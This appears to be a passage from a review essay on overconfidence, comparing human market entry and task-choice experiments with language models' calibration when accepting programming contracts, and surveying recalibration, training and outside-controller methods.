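Economists have studied the same problem in people who start businesses. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Camerer and Lovallo, 1999), participants decided whether to enter a market that had room for only some of them. Entrants' payoffs depended on their rank, and those ranked too low lost money. Rank was random in one condition and, in the other, depended on participants' scores on a skill test they took after making all their decisions. More people entered when rank depended on skill.

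Camerer and Lovallo concluded that people were overconfident about their skill relative to their rivals. Most participants correctly predicted how many others would enter, so they were not simply underestimating how many rivals they would face.

Hogarth and Karelaia, in *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*, argue that the difference in entry between random and skill-based ranks doesn't show overconfidence. People have some idea of their ability, so those who expect to do well have a good reason to enter when ranks depend on skill. Nobody has reason to think their chances are better than average when ranks are random.

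For example, suppose only the most skilled fifth of people succeed in a market, where success gains $3 and failure loses $1, so entering breaks even at a 25% chance of success. People who know nothing about their skill have a 20% chance and should stay out. Now suppose some of them learn that their chance is 50%. They should enter, since entering is worth $1 on average, but half of them will still fail. Entry and failures have both increased, although everyone's estimate is calibrated.

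Hogarth and Karelaia's model of entry has the same structure. Each person has a true level of skill and an imperfect estimate of it, and enters if the expected payoff is positive. Errors in these estimates lead some people to enter when they shouldn't and keep out others who would have succeeded. Only the mistaken entries are visible, because a business that nobody starts can't succeed or fail. Hogarth and Karelaia found that some people enter and fail even if everyone underestimates their own skill.

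A high failure rate is weak evidence of overconfidence, both for entrepreneurs and for models that accept contracts. Average losses are stronger evidence, because people with calibrated estimates who enter only when the expected payoff is positive should make money as a group. Even losses don't prove a general bias. People who take noisy estimates at face value can lose money because the options they choose tend to be ones they overestimated, an effect called the optimizer's curse.

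Surveys of entrepreneurs' confidence are hard to interpret without good data on how often new businesses succeed. Hogarth and Karelaia describe a survey of 2,994 entrepreneurs in which 81% put their chance of success at 70% or more and a third said they were certain to succeed. They cite one estimate that 75% of new businesses close within five years, which would make these answers far too optimistic. They also cite an estimate that only about a third fail within four years, because many owners of closed businesses consider them successful. On that estimate, a 70% chance would be about right, but the third who were certain would still be overconfident as a group.

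Accepting a programming contract also differs from entering a market because a model only has to judge whether its own code will pass, while Camerer and Lovallo's participants had to judge whether they were better than their rivals. People can err in opposite directions on these two judgments. For example, they tend to overestimate their own performance on hard tasks but often think they are worse than others at unfamiliar ones such as juggling.

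### People who choose between tasks

Participants in a newer experiment did not compete with each other, so it is closer to the contract experiment. Gill and Qiao (2026), in *Choosing Complexity*, had 307 students choose between a simpler and a more complex task in each of two rounds. Each task was to type 20 letters within a minute, following a rule about which letter to type next. The complex task paid more for success, and failure paid $1 on either task. In pilot sessions, another group of students did all four tasks without choosing, and their results show how hard the tasks were.

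| Task | Payment for success | Success rate in the pilot | Expected payment at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, simpler | $5.00 | 98.1% | $4.92 |
| Pair 1, more complex | $9.00 | 51.5% | $5.12 |
| Pair 2, simpler | $6.50 | 75.7% | $5.16 |
| Pair 2, more complex | $11.00 | 43.2% | $5.32 |

The two tasks in each pair were worth nearly the same at the average success rates. The better choice therefore depended on whether a student was more or less able than average, which an overconfident person would misjudge.

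Gill and Qiao measured overconfidence by asking the students how many of 11 reasoning puzzles they thought they had solved and subtracting the number they had solved. Among students with the same puzzle score, those who overestimated it by two were 21 percentage points more likely to choose the complex task than those who underestimated it by two.

To judge the choices, the researchers had to estimate each student's chance of succeeding at the task they had not attempted. By these estimates, students chose the task with the higher expected payoff about 75% of the time. In all other cases, they chose the complex task when the simpler one was worth more. The average choice was worth 91% of the best available one, which implies that students gave up about a third of the expected payment when they chose wrongly.

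Some students may have chosen too cautiously even though the researchers counted none. They treated a student's choices as evidence of skill, so choosing the simpler task lowered the student's estimated chance of success on the complex one. This makes sense if people know something about their own ability, but it makes both overly cautious and overconfident choices harder to detect.

Overconfidence was linked much less strongly to losses than to choosing the complex task. More overconfident students made somewhat fewer optimal choices, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they gave up no more expected payment than others. In the second pair, they earned more than other students with the same puzzle score. Gill and Qiao suggest that the overconfident students may have had a useful ability that the puzzles did not measure. If so, some students who were overconfident about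 the puzzles were still right to expect success at the typing task.

The students also did not overestimate their puzzle scores on average, since the errors in their estimates were spread roughly evenly around zero. Overconfidence about the puzzles therefore cannot by itself explain why all the detected mistakes were in one direction. The students may have overestimated their chances on the complex tasks, or they may have been willing to take a risk for the larger payment. Gill and Qiao did not ask them to estimate their chance of success on each task, which is needed to distinguish a coherent choice based on a bad estimate from a taste for risk.

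## Correcting the probabilities and correcting the decision rule

An overconfident model loses less if its estimates become more accurate, or if it becomes more cautious about acting on them. Researchers have tried showing models their own failures, adjusting their stated probabilities, training them further, and giving some decisions to a separate program. Some of these methods improve calibration, others improve discrimination or the decision rule, and few improve all three.

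### Learning from failed contracts

In the contract experiment, a model that accepted everything failed about half of its attempts, which is strong evidence against estimates of 90%. Suppose a model estimates a 90% chance of success on each of its first eight contracts and fails four of them. If the estimates were right, it would fail four or more only about once in 200 runs.

GPT-4.1 hardly responded to this evidence. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its stated probabilities somewhat, and by the fifth contract it was accepting only about half the time. It also earned more. But Barkan and colleagues found that Sonnet's AUROC did not improve, while GPT-4.1's improved slightly.

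Profit can rise without better discrimination because a model that accepts every contract does not use the discrimination it already has. The table gives invented figures for 20 contracts, ten of which the model can do.

| Stated probability | Contracts it can do | Contracts it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 2 |
| 85% | 3 | 3 |
| 80% | 2 | 5 |

With an acceptance threshold of 78% and stakes of $1, the model accepts all 20 contracts and earns nothing. If it lowers every estimate by four percentage points, its estimates for the contracts in the bottom row fall to 76%, so it declines them. It then accepts 13 contracts, completes eight and earns $3. Its AUROC is still about 0.70, because lowering every estimate by the same amount doesn't change their order.

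The average estimate in this example falls by only four points, but the acceptance rate falls from 100% to 65% because many estimates were just above the model's high threshold. In the real experiment, too, experience mainly changed how many contracts the models accepted. It improved calibration a little and discrimination hardly at all.

The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned in the same way. More capable models tended to learn better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model, and several smaller models became worse at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones.

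A model keeps what it learns this way only while the earlier contracts remain in its context. In a new conversation, it starts again with its original estimates unless someone gives it a record of those contracts.

### Correcting estimates from past results

A user can also keep the record and correct the estimates without involving the model. This is called recalibration. The user groups past tasks by stated probability and replaces each new estimate with the success rate of its group. The table shows an invented record of 60 tasks.

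| Stated probability | Tasks | Successes | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 80–89% | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| Below 80% | 10 | 2 | 20% |

If the model gives a new task a 95% chance of success, the user corrects this to 60%. With a reward and penalty of $1 each, break-even is 50%, so the model should accept the task. If the penalty is $4, break-even is 80%, so the model should decline. A task rated at 85% has a corrected probability of 45%, so the model should decline it at either penalty.

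This version is known as histogram binning. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) compares it with isotonic regression and Platt scaling. Isotonic regression never lets the corrected probability fall as the stated one rises. If ten tasks rated 80–84% succeeded half the time and ten rated 85–89% succeeded 40% of the time, it would merge the two groups and correct both to 45%. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, so it can correct 91% and 99% differently even when the record is too small to put them in separate groups.

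All these methods can improve calibration but leave discrimination about the same, because two tasks the model rates at 95% receive the same corrected probability even if one is much harder.

Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested isotonic regression and Platt scaling on five open models answering mathematics questions. They used token probabilities to calculate confidence in finished answers, so the results may not carry over fully to estimates made before attempting a task. On one hard question set, Llama-3.1-8B answered 35% of questions correctly, and its confidence had a calibration error of 62 percentage points. Isotonic regression reduced the error to 6 points, and a form of Platt scaling reduced it to 9. As few as 50 past results were often enough to improve calibration substantially.

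The corrections were much less reliable on other tasks. When Ma and colleagues applied Llama's isotonic correction from the hard questions to an easier set, calibration error rose by 19 points. A correction fitted to a different model, Qwen3-4B, raised Llama's error on the easier set by 46 points. Some transfers helped, such as the correction from the easier set, which reduced Llama's error on the hard one by 21 points. But a user who has no results for a new type of task cannot know whether a correction will reduce the error or increase it.

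Success rates estimated from few tasks are also imprecise. A rate of 60% based on 30 tasks has a standard error of about 9 points, and a rate of 20% based on ten tasks has one of about 13. High penalties require far more data. At a penalty of $100 and a reward of $1, a user would need about 300 successes without a failure to be 95% confident that a group's true success rate was above break-even.

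Isotonic regression can hide this uncertainty because it assigns a probability of exactly 100% to a top group in which every past attempt succeeded (*Beyond ECE*, 2026). A model using that probability would accept such tasks at any penalty. In tests with ordinary statistical classifiers rather than language models, isotonic regression raised the number of datasets with risky levels of confidence from 6 to 11 out of 15, while Platt scaling lowered it to 3.

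A record of real work also lacks results for the tasks the model declined. If the model attempts only tasks it gives more than an 80% chance of success, the user cannot tell from the record whether its lower estimates are too high or too low. The user can find out by having the model attempt some of the declined tasks in a setting where failure does no harm.

### Training models to predict their success

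Training can improve discrimination as well as calibration, because it changes the model that makes the estimates. One common approach is to reward the model according to the Brier score. If it states a probability *c*, and *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the reward is

1 − (*c* − *Y*)².

Suppose the true chance of success is 20%. The model's expected reward is 0.84 if it states 20% and 0.35 if it states 90%. Stating the true probability always gives the highest expected reward.

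*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* used this reward and variants of it to train a 7-billion-parameter agent on household tasks in a text-based game. The agent attempted each task six times and, at every step, stated its chance of eventual success. Training reduced its calibration error from 42 points to between 5 and 12, without changing how often it completed tasks. Much of the reduction came from lowering all the estimates. The average stated probability fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts.

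Training also improved discrimination. At the first step, before the agent had received any feedback, AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. The trained agent was better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but no better at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task.

This training did not help much once the agent had taken a few steps, because the untrained agent could already rank tasks fairly well by then. If the agent had continued with only the half of the tasks it rated highest early on, it would have succeeded on 36% of them before training and 35–36% after. Training mainly made the ranking available sooner, which matters when the agent has to accept or decline at the start.

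Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, directly trained a model to choose, before answering a question, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger model. They first sampled five answers to each question to find out whether the model could solve it, then rewarded the model when its choice matched the result.

They scored the choices by macro F1, which combines how well a model identifies the questions it should solve and those it should delegate, with 1 as a perfect score. On mathematics questions, this training raised Qwen3-4B's score from 0.51 to 0.80 and left its mathematical ability intact. Training the model instead to copy the correct choices without any reasoning preserved only 13% of that ability.

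The overall acceptance rate is a poor measure of success. After another version of training by imitation, Qwen3-4B attempted 82.4% of questions, almost exactly the 81.8% it could solve. But only 79% of its individual choices were correct, compared with 88% for the model trained by reward.

The gains carried over to programming. Untrained Qwen3-4B chose to attempt all 722 Python test problems and scored 0.41. Training on science questions alone raised the score to 0.63. The trained models' choices also matched their own success rates more closely than they matched an unrelated model's success rates, so the models had learned about their own abilities as well as about which problems are hard.

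However, this training took no account of stakes. In mathematics, it rewarded choosing to solve a question if any of the five sampled answers was correct. A question that the model has a 20% chance of solving meets this condition 67% of the time. If the model had one attempt, gaining $1 for a correct answer and losing $1 for a wrong one, it would lose $0.60 on average by accepting the question.

### Training models to respond to the penalty

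In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to adjust its threshold for answering or abstaining to the required accuracy stated in the prompt. In training, the model earned 1 for a correct answer, earned 0 for abstaining, and lost *p*/(1 − *p*) for a wrong answer. This penalty is equivalent to requiring an accuracy of *p*, so a requirement of 80% corresponds to a penalty of 4.

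An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, used the same rewards, but the model ignored the requirement. He and colleagues traced this to a standard step in the training algorithm. The algorithm samples several answers to a question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half the answers are right and half are wrong:

- With a penalty of 1, the rewards are 1 and −1. Their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1, so the results are 1 and −1.
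- With a penalty of 9, the rewards are 1 and −9. Their average is −4 and their standard deviation is 5, so the results are again 1 and −1.

The model therefore receives the same training signal at both penalties. The size of the penalty can matter only if the sample contains correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such samples were rare.

He and colleagues removed the division, so the results in the example become ±1 and ±5. Questions with high penalties then dominated training and made it unstable. They therefore gradually scaled down the rewards and penalties at high requirements, keeping their ratio the same.

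As the requirement rose from 10% to 90%, the resulting version of Qwen3-4B abstained on about 49% of questions, up from 19%, averaged over eight question sets. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%. When it had to answer every question, it was about as accurate as after ordinary training. Mohamadi and colleagues had argued that one model could not adapt to every penalty, and had trained a separate model for each.

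The model still answered too often when the requirement was high. Its accuracy was 81% when 90% was required. Under the equivalent penalty of 9 points per wrong answer, the model would lose an average of about 0.9 points per answer. The shortfall was largest on hard factual questions, but accuracy on competition mathematics generally met the requirement.

He and colleagues also compared their method with one that trains a model to state its confidence and then applies the threshold outside the model. With a larger, 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the two methods had similar error rates when they answered the same share of questions, so their discrimination was similar. The model trained on explicit requirements followed them more closely, especially the high ones, so its advantage was mainly in the decision rule.

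The model reported no probability, so we cannot check its choices for coherence. It could also work out an answer before abstaining, unlike a model that has to accept or decline a task in advance. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a method that keeps the stated confidence. The method rewards a model for ranking its answers so that the model can give as many as possible within a chosen error rate.

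### Training choices to follow stated probabilities

A model that responds to penalties may still do so incoherently. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) distinguish two forms of incoherence. The model may change its probability estimate when it sees the payoffs, or it may choose an action that contradicts the probability it has just stated.

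One case describes a student who may drop out. Offering support to a student who would have stayed costs 100, and failing to support one who drops out costs 1,000. Offering support is therefore the better choice if the chance of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or about 9%. Suppose a model puts the chance at 5% from the description alone. If it raises its estimate to 30% after seeing the costs and offers support, its action follows from its new estimate, but the costs have distorted that estimate. If it keeps its estimate at 5% and still offers support, the error is in the choice. A test that measured only the final action could not distinguish these errors.

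The researchers built 200 such cases from 20 public datasets. They asked the model for the probability five times without mentioning payoffs and took the average as its belief. In new conversations, they added five pairs of costs in eight forms, such as an insurance purchase, a bet or a trade, and the model gave a probability and an action in the same reply. Because a model's estimates vary even when the prompt is the same, the researchers measured that variation and counted only changes larger than it.

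They tested six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their choices contradicted the probability they gave in the same reply. Seeing the payoffs also shifted their estimates by about 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would explain.

To correct this, the researchers fine-tuned each model on examples that combined its own average belief with the best action for that belief. If a model's average estimate of the student's risk was 30%, its training example contained 30% and the decision to offer support. In a second version, the example also contained the model's own reasoning about the probability, followed by a calculation of the expected payoffs. They never used the real outcomes as training targets.

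Training without reasoning made every model more coherent, including in subject areas left out of its training. For five of the six models, the rate of contradictory choices in new areas was within 3 percentage points of the rate in familiar ones. The improvement carried over less well to new ways of presenting the costs. When the researchers excluded a whole class of presentations from training, such as both the bet and the trade, 16–43% of choices in that class were still contradictory. The shift in probabilities, by contrast, hardly depended on the presentation but was two to three times as large in new subject areas as in familiar ones.

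Training with reasoning produced the most coherent choices. Three of the larger models contradicted themselves in fewer than 2% of cases when the presentation was familiar, though reasoning without training had already reduced their error rate to 5–8%. On unfamiliar classes of presentation, three models did worse after training than with only a prompt to reason. They had partly learned to handle particular forms of the problem rather than the general rule.

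In some cases, Yamin and colleagues also replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. The threshold depends on both costs, so if either is missing, the model should give its probability, name what is missing and decline to choose. Untrained models that answered directly recognised which costs were present or missing in only 11–43% of cases. Training raised this to 85% for the smallest Gemma model and at least 93% for the others.

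Learning to notice missing costs made the models worse at using both costs when they were present. They still chose against their own probabilities in 12–27% of complete cases. The researchers therefore used one fine-tuned model to check whether each case was complete, and gave the complete cases to another trained only to decide. This combination gave fully correct responses in 88–99% of cases for five of the six models.

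This training makes a model more coherent without making its probabilities more accurate. If a model estimates a student's chance of dropping out at 30% and the true chance is 3%, the training teaches it to keep that estimate and to offer support that isn't justified. Applied to programming contracts, the same method could remove the caution that protects some overconfident models from losses. One solution would be to use past results to correct the probabilities before using them as training targets. Yamin and colleagues did not test this, and their cases concerned outside events rather than the model's own success.

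### Giving the decision to an outside controller

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and have a separate program decide whether it should continue. *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (Vats, 2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on terminal tasks. The program, called a controller, stepped in after repeated failures, when the agent seemed stuck, after every ten steps, and when the agent said it had finished. During the work, it could abandon the task or tell the agent to continue, investigate the problem, or try a different approach. At the end, it could accept the work or ask the agent to check it.

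Vats compared four controllers with an agent working alone. One followed fixed rules, one was the small language model Claude Haiku 5.5, and one was Jev 1.13, a cheap model built to choose between given options and report probabilities. The fourth chose at random, picking each option as often as Jev had in earlier tests. Each arrangement attempted 21 tasks three times.

| Controller | Attempts that passed | Cost per attempt | Requests to check work, per attempt |
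|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | $0.177 | none |
| Fixed rules | 73.0% | $0.191 | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 76.2% | $0.213 | 1.30 |
| Jev 1.13 | 73.0% | $0.206 | 0.51 |
| Random choices | 71.4% | $0.156 | 0.33 |

Jev raised the cost of a typical task by 19% and left the pass rate unchanged. The cost increase is well supported, since it appeared on 15 of the 21 tasks. The effect on the pass rate is much less certain, because with so few tasks it could be anything from a fall of 11 points to a rise of 13.

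Jev was fairly good at distinguishing runs that would pass from runs that would fail. Its probability that the work was complete had an AUROC of 0.78 for predicting a pass. But it was poorly calibrated. Its average probability was 50%, although 87% of the runs passed, whereas most models are overconfident about their own work. It therefore asked for a check in more than half of these cases, and most of the work it flagged was correct.

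Better calibration would have prevented many of these checks, but the controller also lacked a rule for deciding when a check is worthwhile. Even the runs that Jev gave less than a 50% chance of passing passed 79% of the time. Checking them makes sense only if the agent is likely enough to find and fix an error in the other 21%, and if the gain outweighs the resources used by the unnecessary checks.

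The option to abandon a task could have saved money, but no controller ever used it. When the agent worked alone, 10 of its 17 failed attempts ended only because it reached a limit on time or spending. On one task, all 15 attempts ended this way.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, had more success with a controller trained on payoffs. Before an agent began a customer service task, the controller went down a ranked list of tools, such as database searches, and chose where to stop, which set how many the agent could use. Training weighted each wrong decision to stop or continue by the payoff it would lose.

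This differs from predicting whether the current tools are enough and stopping when the probability is high. Suppose there is a 60% chance that they are enough, completing the task is worth $1, and the next tool costs $0.10. The controller should stop if adding the tool raises the chance to 65%, but continue if it raises the chance to 90%. The 60% estimate is the same in both cases, so it can't determine the right choice even if it is perfectly calibrated. In a live test, the trained controller reduced the number of tools available to the agent from 7 to an average of 4.4, with about the same success rate.
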